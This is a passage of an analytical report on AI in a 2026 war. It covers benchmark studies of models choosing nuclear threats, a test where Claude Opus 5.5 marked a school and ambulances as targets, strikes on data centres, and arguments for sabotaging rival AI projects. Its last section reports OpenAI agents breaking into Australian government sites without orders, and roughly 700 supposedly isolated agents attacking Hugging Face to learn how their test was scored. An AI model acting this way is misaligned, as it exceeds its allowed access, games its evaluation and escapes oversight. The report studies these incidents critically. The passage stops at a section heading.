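Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test that makes models easier to compare. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Of these, 76 asked what a nuclear-armed state should do in a crisis, with five choices:

- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
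- the use of conventional force
- a nuclear threat
- the use of nuclear weapons

They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times, with the choices in random order, and collected 380,560 answers. For each model, they calculated the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use, weighting every scenario equally.

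This share ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. An earlier Claude used them in most of Payne's games. The results may differ because models in those games had to respond, turn after turn, to a rival that was also escalating. The two versions of Claude may also differ.

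The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation came from a setting the researchers chose that adds randomness to each answer, which a military system could reduce. An officer who asks only once would still not know whether a second attempt would have produced the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

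The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 percent when they advised the United States, the lowest rate of the nine countries. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised a model's rate by at most 8 percentage points, and made no significant difference for several models.

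Jensen and colleagues warn that no one would use a model in practice by asking it multiple-choice questions. When allowed to, the models rejected all the listed crisis options in 12 of 64 answers, usually in order to combine options or attach conditions. The researchers also had no answers from human experts, so they could not tell whether American officers would choose nuclear options more or less often than the models' 10 percent rate. Another study they cite, a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options, compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

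### A newer test, on pictures of Minab

The models in both nuclear studies were old by the autumn of 2026. In November the American evaluation firm Vals AI tested newer ones on a more limited task, drawing boxes around military targets in pictures. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of responses to plain requests about computer-generated drone footage. In some frames it marked ambulances and medical staff.

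The researchers also showed the models real satellite pictures of Minab. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 percent of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, while OpenAI's three models never did. Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 percent of its responses to satellite pictures, compared with 6 percent for a Claude model released a year earlier. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

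Anthropic's rules, announced on 8 October, forbid customers from using Claude to build targeting software. A month later, its best-known model would pick targets for anyone who asked. Anthropic both wrote the rules and trained the model, so a developer may not fully control its model's behaviour even before a customer receives it.

The test does not show that Claude caused the Minab strike. Vals used a later model, and a single picture leaves out the maps and other information that officers have. But if outdated maps caused the strike, a useful assistant would have noticed a school in the picture and questioned the maps, while Opus 5.5 would usually have agreed with them.

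### Refusal, advice and speed

Anthropic's refusal was the only important decision in this case that a developer made against its government's wishes. It had very little visible effect on the war. American forces reportedly kept using Claude, and other developers were willing to take Anthropic's place. The refusal might have mattered more if every leading company had insisted on the same two limits in enforceable terms. Even that would not have stopped a bombing campaign in which officers, at least formally, approved the targets. It would have restricted weapons that choose their own targets, which may matter more in a later war.

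The evidence that a model's advice could escalate a war comes entirely from simulations. In these, models from several companies readily threatened nuclear force, and their answers varied between runs, so worry is reasonable. But none of the simulations included a chain of human officers who could reject the advice, and nobody has shown that a model's recommendation led to a strike in Iran that officers would not otherwise have ordered.

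The best-supported effect of AI is faster targeting. Named commanders said that it let them find and attack targets faster, and they attacked thousands within weeks. But they had reasons to praise a system they had paid for, and Stanley was speaking at its maker's event. It is also unclear how many of the 13,000 targets American forces would have hit without it. Still, a staff that can produce a new target list in minutes can keep up a heavier bombardment with the same number of people, though each has less time to check an address. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to accept the machine's output.

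Faster targeting may have escalated the war in this sense, but the government chose to fight at that pace. If Palantir or Anthropic had sold it nothing, it would still have had other suppliers and its own analysts, though the campaign would probably have been slower. Investigators could learn more by comparing Maven's suggestions with the strikes officers approved and checking how often and why officers rejected targets. The Pentagon presumably has those records, but the developers would probably need its permission to see them.

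## AI data centres as targets: the Gulf strikes of 2026 and the argument for preventive attack

The AI models that American officers used against Iran run in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. In 2026 Iran attacked several data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, which had not started the war. They belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents computing power to banks, shops and governments. Iran said it chose them because of the company's work for the American military.

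A state might also attack an AI project in peacetime because it fears what the project's owner could do if the project succeeded. No state is known to have done this, but some writers on strategy think it could happen.

### The strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes damage at a third, in Bahrain, to debris from a nearby strike, and Amazon also described a near miss there. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) cites a claim by Iran's Fars News Agency that the Bahrain site was a deliberate target, though Iran had an obvious reason to claim the damage as a hit. Some accounts date the strikes to 2 March, when Amazon confirmed the damage at all three sites.

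AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that it keeps apart so that one zone can fail without the others. Nhamo (2026), in *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road*, writes that the drones put two of the UAE's three zones out of service. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. The strikes also set off the fire-suppression systems, and the water caused some of the damage. According to Mint's *Decoded* (2026), AWS admitted in September that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had restored their work elsewhere from copies.

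At about 1 a.m. on 11 March, a missile hit a Tehran building housing the data centre of Bank Sepah, a large public bank with old links to the military. According to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, the centre held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. Iranian state media reported the death of at least one employee on duty. The bank blamed both the United States and Israel in a statement carried by Gooya News' *حمله موشکی به دیتاسنتر بانک سپه، واکنش تند قرارگاه خاتم الانبیا* (2026). Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, writes that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre, probably this one, in response to Iran's strikes. It has not been publicly established who fired the missile.

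Later that day a spokesman for Iran's military command said the attack on the bank was "forcing our hand to target economic centres and banks". A news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE: six belonging to IBM, five each to Amazon and Microsoft, four to Google, and three each to Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle. Iran had hit Amazon ten days earlier, so the bank strike did not start these attacks, though it may have led Iran to threaten more companies.

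At the end of March, channels linked to the Guards named 18 companies as targets and told their employees to leave their workplaces by 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026) lists Tesla, Boeing, JP Morgan and the Abu Dhabi AI firm G42 among them. On 1 April an Iranian strike again damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at "a facility of a company" but did not name it.

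On 21 July the Guards fired cruise missiles at Amazon's Bahrain site and claimed to have destroyed it completely. Satellite pictures showed extensive damage, and Amazon declined to comment.

Goldman dates the first attack on the Bahrain site to 30 April, which is probably a mistake, since other reports describe damage there on 1 March and 1 April. Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes* also mentions an earlier disruption that Amazon blamed on "drone activity". Goldman's combined total of at least five data centres hit by Iran or the United States is harder to check. Two sites in the UAE, one in Bahrain and one in Tehran make four. The April or July attack would add a fifth if it hit a different building in Bahrain, where Amazon has three zones.

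### Russia and Ukraine take it up

In late September Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres. Russia said the centres processed intelligence for Ukraine's army, but offered no evidence. In October Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, and then one belonging to Sberbank, the country's largest bank. The Yandex data centre hit at Sasovo on 8 October was in a converted part of a machine-tool plant, and it is unclear whether Ukraine was aiming at the servers or the factory. Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026) cites an unnamed senior official as saying the Ukrainians wanted to show that they could respond in kind.

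*The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (CEOBS, 2026) cites a conservative NBC estimate of at least 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. Microsoft said in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets, although reports often call the March 2026 strikes the first of their kind. The strikes on Amazon were the first known armed attacks on a commercial cloud that anyone can rent.

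### What Iran said it was attacking

Fars said the March strike in Bahrain was meant to find out what these centres did for the enemy's military and intelligence services. In July the Guards said they had struck Amazon again because it provided cloud services to American military intelligence. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), Iranian media also called the July strike retaliation for an American attack, a day or two earlier, on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the choice of Amazon and the other the timing.

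Iran was right that Amazon works for the American military. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies, and it hosts the Maven targeting system. But nobody has shown that the sites in the UAE or Bahrain did any of this work. The American military's classified computing usually runs on separate, secured Amazon servers. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings it hit. It is not publicly known whether the strikes affected any American military system.

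Iran more probably wanted to make the war more damaging for its opponents. The Gulf states have spent years and a great deal of money presenting themselves as a safe place for foreign technology companies. A cheap drone can damage that reputation even if it destroys nothing of military value, and the companies it frightens also matter to the American stock market. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Turkish news agency Anadolu, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that Iran was trying to coerce the United States and the Gulf states into stopping their operations. The list of 18 companies supports his view, because it includes JP Morgan, and attacking a bank would be unlikely to impair American targeting.

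### When one building serves a bank and an army

Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict whom Mitk.am quotes, said that under the Geneva Conventions a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. He thought there might be grounds for an attack if the attacker knew that the building stored military intelligence or powered the army's AI tools.

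An attack on a building that meets both conditions must also be proportionate to be lawful. RUSI says the military benefit must exceed the civilian harm. The usual wording is somewhat looser and forbids civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the expected advantage. A data centre can hold hospital records and run payments for a whole country, so an attack could harm civilians far away even if nobody was inside.

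Iran's strikes in the UAE probably fail this test. If Iran did not know whether the buildings were used for military work, it had no basis for expecting a military advantage from destroying them. Amazon can also move work elsewhere. If a targeting program can be running in another country within hours, destroying a building that might host it gains the attacker very little, while local firms without backups lose their data for good. Even if the strikes had passed the test, Iran's right to attack the UAE at all would depend on other rules and on what the UAE had done in the war.

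The strike on Bank Sepah is a harder case. The attackers seem to have known what was in the building, and the bank paid soldiers. But paying an army contributes to its fighting much less directly than guiding its missiles does, and if handling payroll were enough to make a bank a target, most large banks in a country at war would be targets. The disruption to pay was apparently temporary, and ordinary customers lost online banking.

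Most of the necessary facts are secret. Cloud companies do not publish client lists or say which buildings handle each client's work, and that work moves between buildings. Nhamo points out that an attacker never has to show which customer justified the strike, and the defender cannot show that no customer did. AWS could reduce this uncertainty by keeping military work in separate buildings and saying so, but that would also tell an enemy which buildings to attack.

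### Whether the firms widened the war

Iran would almost certainly have attacked the UAE and Bahrain even if Amazon had no buildings there. To Vima's *Γιατί το Ιράν στοχοποιεί τα data centers των χωρών του Κόλπου;* (2026) reports that by early April Iran had fired more than 4,000 missiles, drones and other projectiles at the states of the Gulf Cooperation Council. Only a handful of these were known strikes on data centres. Most of these countries also had American bases, refineries or ports that Iran could and did hit. In August, Iran threatened the Gulf states' energy sites to get their governments to talk Washington out of another attack, according to five sources in The Straits Times' *Iran threatens to hit Gulf states if US launches new strikes* (2026).

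The firms did give Iran more targets. By October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, was threatening undersea cables, data centres and AI facilities in seven Gulf countries if the war resumed, according to Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*. The UAE's government had chosen to host the companies without deciding to join the war. That choice was partly political, because Gulf states promised the United States more than $2 trillion in AI-related investments on condition that they also gave up equivalent Chinese technology. Iran therefore had some grounds for treating American data centres in the Gulf as part of an alliance.

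Lithuania is a better example of a firm endangering a country that is not at war. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and the prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the target was more likely the Starlink equipment there, which Ukraine's army depends on, than the servers. Russia has not fired missiles at Lithuania, a NATO member, but if it commissioned the attempted arson, the firm's business gave Russia a reason to attack there in a way it could deny.

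A change in American policy could make such attacks much more dangerous. Emily Harding of CSIS wants the United States to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country itself, without naming the companies, and to respond with "decisive force" the first time the policy is tested. Her reasons are that these companies have no air defences and that the military needs them. But a company that built in Abu Dhabi because land was cheap would then also be deciding where the United States might have to fight. The policy would have made little difference in March, when the United States was already fighting Iran. If a third country attacked a data centre in peacetime, however, the policy could lead to war over what would otherwise be a loss of property.

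### The argument for sabotage in peacetime

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage when the rival is not about to attack. The best-known argument that AI might provoke one is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. It goes roughly as follows:

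1. A company or government may build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. Such a system could speed up further AI research, so a small lead could grow quickly.
2. The owner might turn that lead into weapons or cyberattacks that no rival could resist, or might lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten a rival state's survival.
3. The rival cannot simply wait, because it may be too weak to stop the project once the project has succeeded.
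4. The rival can still damage the project beforehand. It could spy on it, bribe an insider to corrupt the model, attack the power or cooling systems through a computer network, or in the last resort bomb the data centre.
5. Each state knows that its rivals could do this, and therefore holds back from trying to dominate through AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend making clear which acts of sabotage would follow which provocations, building data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see more of each other's projects.

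The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an unmistakable attack. A state that relied on sabotage would have to act before the dangerous system existed, based on a forecast of what someone else's computers would be able to do.

### Why a rival might not attack

A rival's decision can be written as a simple comparison. Attacking makes sense only if

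(P − P′) × L > W

P is the chance that the rival will lose its independence to the other side's AI if it does nothing, and P′ is the chance that remains after an attack. L is how bad that loss would be, and W is the expected harm from attacking, including retaliation. The argument for sabotage assumes that P is high, that an attack would reduce it a lot, and that W is bearable, and each of these assumptions is open to doubt.

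P is hard to estimate because progress in AI is hard to see. Satellite photographs can show a data centre and its power lines, but not whether the servers are training a revolutionary model or answering customers' questions. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that mutual sabotage is stable only while states can see each other's projects and reach them. They think both conditions probably hold now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but better methods could reduce that number. A project's security would also have to stop terrorists from stealing the model while still letting foreign governments spy on the project and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to advanced AI.

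States have also not agreed on the point at which a project becomes intolerable. A nuclear weapons programme has physical steps that inspectors can look for, such as enriching uranium beyond what a power station needs, whereas AI developers release a somewhat better model every few months. A rival that waits for proof of a decisive advantage may act too late, but one that attacks earlier may start a war over a system that gives no such advantage, such as a programming assistant.

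An attack might not lower P much, because computing can be dispersed. *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a Russian strike on 23 September destroyed a data centre of the hosting company MiroHost in Kyiv but affected only about one customer in 20, as the company had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Training a large model is harder to move than a website, since it needs thousands of linked chips that nobody else is using. Yandex lost three supercomputers with American processors, which sanctions make difficult to replace. But an American developer has no such trouble buying chips, its staff would still know how to build the model, and copies of earlier versions would survive elsewhere. The attack might delay the project by some months, but the American government would then very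 likely pay to finish it faster, so P′ could be higher than P.

The greatest risk of a preventive attack is retaliation. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in countries it was already attacking, whereas a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) accepts that a government might risk even nuclear war if it believed its country's survival was at stake. But it also cites research concluding that AI is unlikely to give one side lasting dominance, because that side would first have to protect itself from disastrous nuclear retaliation. If the Chinese government trusts that its own missiles would survive, it has much less reason to attack another country's data centres.

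States sometimes attack to prevent a future threat, especially when the target is weaker. Trump boasts that the United States has "knocked out" Iran's nuclear programme. According to Hindustan Times' *Iran threatens US with prolonged, ‘devastating’ war*, he said in early November that American forces could deal with the remaining sites in ten minutes. If a state ever attacks an AI project for this reason, it will more likely be a strong state attacking a weaker one than China attacking the United States. Between the great powers, covert sabotage is much more plausible than bombing, because the attacker could hope to pass it off as an accident or the work of criminals.

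### Lowering a rival's reason to attack

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a preventive attack less tempting while still building powerful AI. Their answer, which they call restraint, is for the United States to convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They argue that restraint deserves comparison with the alternatives, such as keeping the two sides' AI roughly equal or not building superintelligence at all, but they do not claim it is the best policy.

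A US promise not to crush a rival is credible only if breaking it would harm the United States or be impossible. The United States could send a costly signal, such as a public commitment that would damage the country's reputation if a president went back on it. It could also offer what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to crush a rival. The measures they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that developers give their models, building limits into hardware, and changing who in government may use the systems and how.

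Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. The first is that a country needs a good reputation while it depends on trading partners and allies, but might no longer care about it once it could dominate every other country. An aggressive government could therefore behave well until it had the advantage. To rule this out, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to outweigh everything such a government thought it could gain, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they benefited from it.

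Intentions also change. Even if Beijing believed the current president, it would have to consider how his successors might behave with more power than anyone has held before.

Reassuring a rival is easier if it is uncertain to begin with, as it surely would be. P in the comparison above depends on whether AI can provide such an advantage at all, whether the United States is about to obtain it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy a rival. To use invented numbers, a Chinese planner might put these chances, each assuming the one before, at 50, 50 and 40 percent, which multiply to 10 percent. If restraint lowers the last figure from 40 to 10 percent, the total falls to 2.5 percent. A planner who thought war worthwhile only above 5 percent would then change his mind, even though he still did not trust the Americans. Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, and it need not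 last forever if the planner expects China to catch up.

### Whether Beijing separates the firm from the state

A 2025 study by Xiao, which Patell and Guest quote, is the best evidence that China's military regards the work of private American AI developers as a state capability rather than as commerce. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, treated private firms' abilities as "an extension of state capabilities". DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so ownership apparently mattered more to these researchers than location.

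This evidence concerns researchers and a board game, not the leaders who would order an attack. Military researchers in any country may also have a reason to present foreign progress as a threat, because doing so helps them win funding. Chinese state media's attacks on Anthropic's commercial motives also make sense only if the company has interests of its own.

Still, Beijing has good reason to see a connection. The Pentagon buys AI from most of the leading American developers, and the American government would probably find a way to get a model it badly wanted. A Chinese planner need only believe that Washington could take over a company's results later, even if it doesn't control the company today. Iran treated Amazon in much the same way, and a state that fears a future weapon will care even less than Iran did about who currently owns it.

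### What the firm adds

A government's AI programme could frighten rival states without any company's involvement, but a private developer's speed, secrecy and public claims affect the danger of conflict.

A company trains its next model when it has the chips and sees a competitor doing the same. It does not normally wait for its government to decide what to tell other countries. If the training produces a sudden advance, the government has to explain to other governments something it did not choose and may not fully understand.

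Commercial secrecy makes this worse. Developers hide their methods and unreleased models from competitors, which leaves foreign intelligence services and, to some degree, the US government guessing. A president who promised Beijing that no American laboratory was close to a decisive advantage would need to know whether this was true, and a Chinese official might reasonably ask how the president knew. Restraint therefore depends partly on people outside the government, particularly if the promise is written into a model that a company trains.

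Companies also have strong reasons to play up their technology, since they need to attract investors and staff, whereas a government building a secret weapon would usually play down what it could do. Several American developers openly say that they aim to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental work, and their leaders talk of a race with China. Investors can discount these claims, but an intelligence analyst may be afraid to, because underestimating a real threat would do the country more harm than overestimating an imaginary one.

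Developers also have a large say in where data centres are built. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco are partners in Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus of 26 square kilometres with an estimated cost of $30 billion. The UAE made the deal with the Trump administration, so the companies did not choose the site alone. The site is within range of Iranian drones, and a state could attack it without hitting American soil. If missiles landed there during another war with Iran, officials in Washington might not be able to tell whether Iran was trying to stop American AI development or just attacking another expensive target in the Gulf.

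## AI agents that entered government systems without orders: Australia, 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. No person had told it to, whereas people decided to limit Starlink's speed and to fire missiles at Amazon's data centres. OpenAI took 54 days to find out and about four more weeks to tell Australia. The agent did little harm, and Australia and the United States are close allies, so the intrusion never threatened to cause a conflict. Between rivals in a crisis, a twelve-week delay could leave a government guessing who had entered its computers and why.

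### What the agent did

The agent was an unreleased OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. This happened between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in San Francisco).

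OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. In November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that the agent had apparently obtained nobody's personal details, and he called the incident minor in terms of privacy. The news still caused widespread shock because Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026).

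OpenAI's models had visited other Australian sites too. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, list four public bodies:

| Body | Unauthorised access? |
| --- | --- |
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Yes, including non-public files |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Yes |
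| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Apparently not |

OpenAI said that its model's activity at the Institute "seemed consistent with public access" and did not meet its threshold for disclosure. The tabled documents describe a failed attempt to reach non-public data there. Both accounts can be true if the model saw only public pages, though the Institute would presumably have wanted to know about the attempt. Other counts range from three websites to at least five in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The counts may differ because some cover websites rather than agencies, or because some include failed attempts.

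### How Australia found out

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion while investigating a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an American site where developers share AI models and code. The company searched the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by 12 August its security team had documented what happened at Medicare. Without the Hugging Face incident, finding the intrusion might have taken much longer than 54 days.

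At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. That was 29 days after 12 August. Some people say 30 days because they count from 11 August, the date in California. OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account.

Australian officials also added some delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* notes that they checked the mailbox only once a day. They found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified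 the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team already knew by the time of that meeting, but it is not clear whether Altman did.

Albanese announced the intrusion on 23 September while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken months to tell his government and had then used a generic public address. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that he promised "legal consequences". He also said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman. He directed his complaint at the company and did not accuse Washington of ordering the intrusion.

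### The apology and the hearing

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* for the access and for its handling of it. The company also set up a local task force on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that the task force was to include independent Australian experts and that OpenAI offered technical help and credits to protect critical infrastructure.

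Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary committee on AI and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who apologized again in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to check agent tests from as far back as November 2025. Governments may therefore hear of further cases months after they happened.

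Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none.

### Australia's response

The committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give Australia's security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in the country.

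On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its departments and agencies, but it did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations. One was to consider a compulsory deadline for reporting AI safety incidents. Another was to explore protection for developers who report promptly, since companies that fear punishment may not report. A third was to consider a new offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent".

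Albanese also announced a regulator that could impose large penalties, and his government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It is considering requiring developers to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, keep up with changing standards and notify the government quickly of incidents. None of this is binding yet, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review created no reporting rule and set no start date.

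OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the June intrusion. HeadTopics reports that the company broke no current law, but the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a prosecutor could have made a case. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, clearly thought the law needed changing, and said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

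The quarrel stayed small partly because both sides wanted to keep doing business. Australia hopes to attract AI investment, and OpenAI is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) cites policy experts who expected the incident to put more pressure on relations with Washington, which Australia's social media ban for teenagers had already strained. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, was less worried. He told Hall that Australia wanted OpenAI to be there and that the two "should be able to figure it out".

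### Hugging Face and other incidents

The attack on Hugging Face was larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated it in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was being scored.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not learn until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. The company confirmed this publicly the next day. An OpenAI employee asked on the 17th whether the company was responsible might well have honestly said no.

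One claim is that Hugging Face first suspected a foreign laboratory. If true, this would be a real example of mistaken technical attribution by the victim of an AI agent. But neither Smalley and Greig nor the Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times mentions this suspicion, and establishing it would require a statement or record from Hugging Face. OpenAI took four days to recognize its own agents, which is better evidence that attribution can fail because it does not depend on what Hugging Face thought.

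Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website, and they copied public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without permission from their trainers. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of at least three organizations, which it did not name. Google's Gemini broke into several systems too, according to Agence France-Presse. Meta has not disclosed an intrusion, though ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said in September the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

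These incidents make the Australian case harder to treat as a rare accident. They also help a developer show that an intrusion was accidental, because a spy service has little reason to send the same kind of agent into a crime statistics bureau, a state health department and an American website for AI developers.

### Whether it was an act of the United States

No government ordered the intrusion, and legally it was very probably not an act of any state. OpenAI is a private company, and no known law gave it public authority to test models on foreign websites. Its Pentagon contracts alone do not satisfy the effective control test. Nothing suggests that American officials knew about OpenAI's testing or adopted the intrusion afterwards.

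The agent chose the target itself, but that does not change this conclusion. State responsibility depends on a connection between a government and the conduct, and here there was no connection between Washington and OpenAI, or between OpenAI's staff and the decision to break in. The agent's independence could matter in a criminal court, where prosecutors often have to prove what a person intended.

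The answer would probably change if a government agency had been running the agent. The International Law Commission's articles do not discuss AI, but a state is responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and it would be strange if a ministry could avoid that rule by giving an official's job to software. The same mistake by the same model would therefore count as an act of the state only if a government agency were running the model.

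The United States did not breach Australia's sovereignty, because the intrusion was not a state's act. If American officials had ordered it, whether it was a breach would depend partly on which country's view of the law one accepts. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he was not persuaded international law contained any such specific rule for cyberspace, apart from the ban on intervening in another country's affairs. Reading unpublished statistics is close to ordinary spying, which international law does not clearly prohibit.

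### Whether Washington should have prevented it

The US government could still have been at fault for failing to stop a private company. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about whether this creates a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice needed to support such a duty.

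Even if the duty exists, Australia would have had a weak case over what happened in June. The "knowingly" requirement would have been hard to meet, because OpenAI itself did not know. Britain was warned about the *Alabama* before the ship sailed, but nobody could have warned the US government about an agent that chose its own target during a test. The public disclosures about Hugging Face and those by Anthropic came at least a month later. The harm was also small, and lawyers who accept the duty generally apply it only to serious consequences.

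A government harmed by a similar intrusion in 2027 would have a better argument, because the US government now knows that agents under test in American laboratories have entered other people's systems. The *Alabama* arbitrators required care in proportion to the risk, and leaving the precautions to the companies might not meet that standard. But Britain had agreed to that arbitration, and the United States has made no similar agreement for AI agents.

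Public comment since September has mostly been about the company. Rajesh Veeraraghavan of Georgetown University told Hall that responsibility should rest solely on the AI companies that made the agents, even if the intent behind an intrusion was unclear. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said the people in charge should be criminally liable, because fines hardly hurt such rich companies. Neither was discussing what one state owes another.

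### The same intrusion during a crisis

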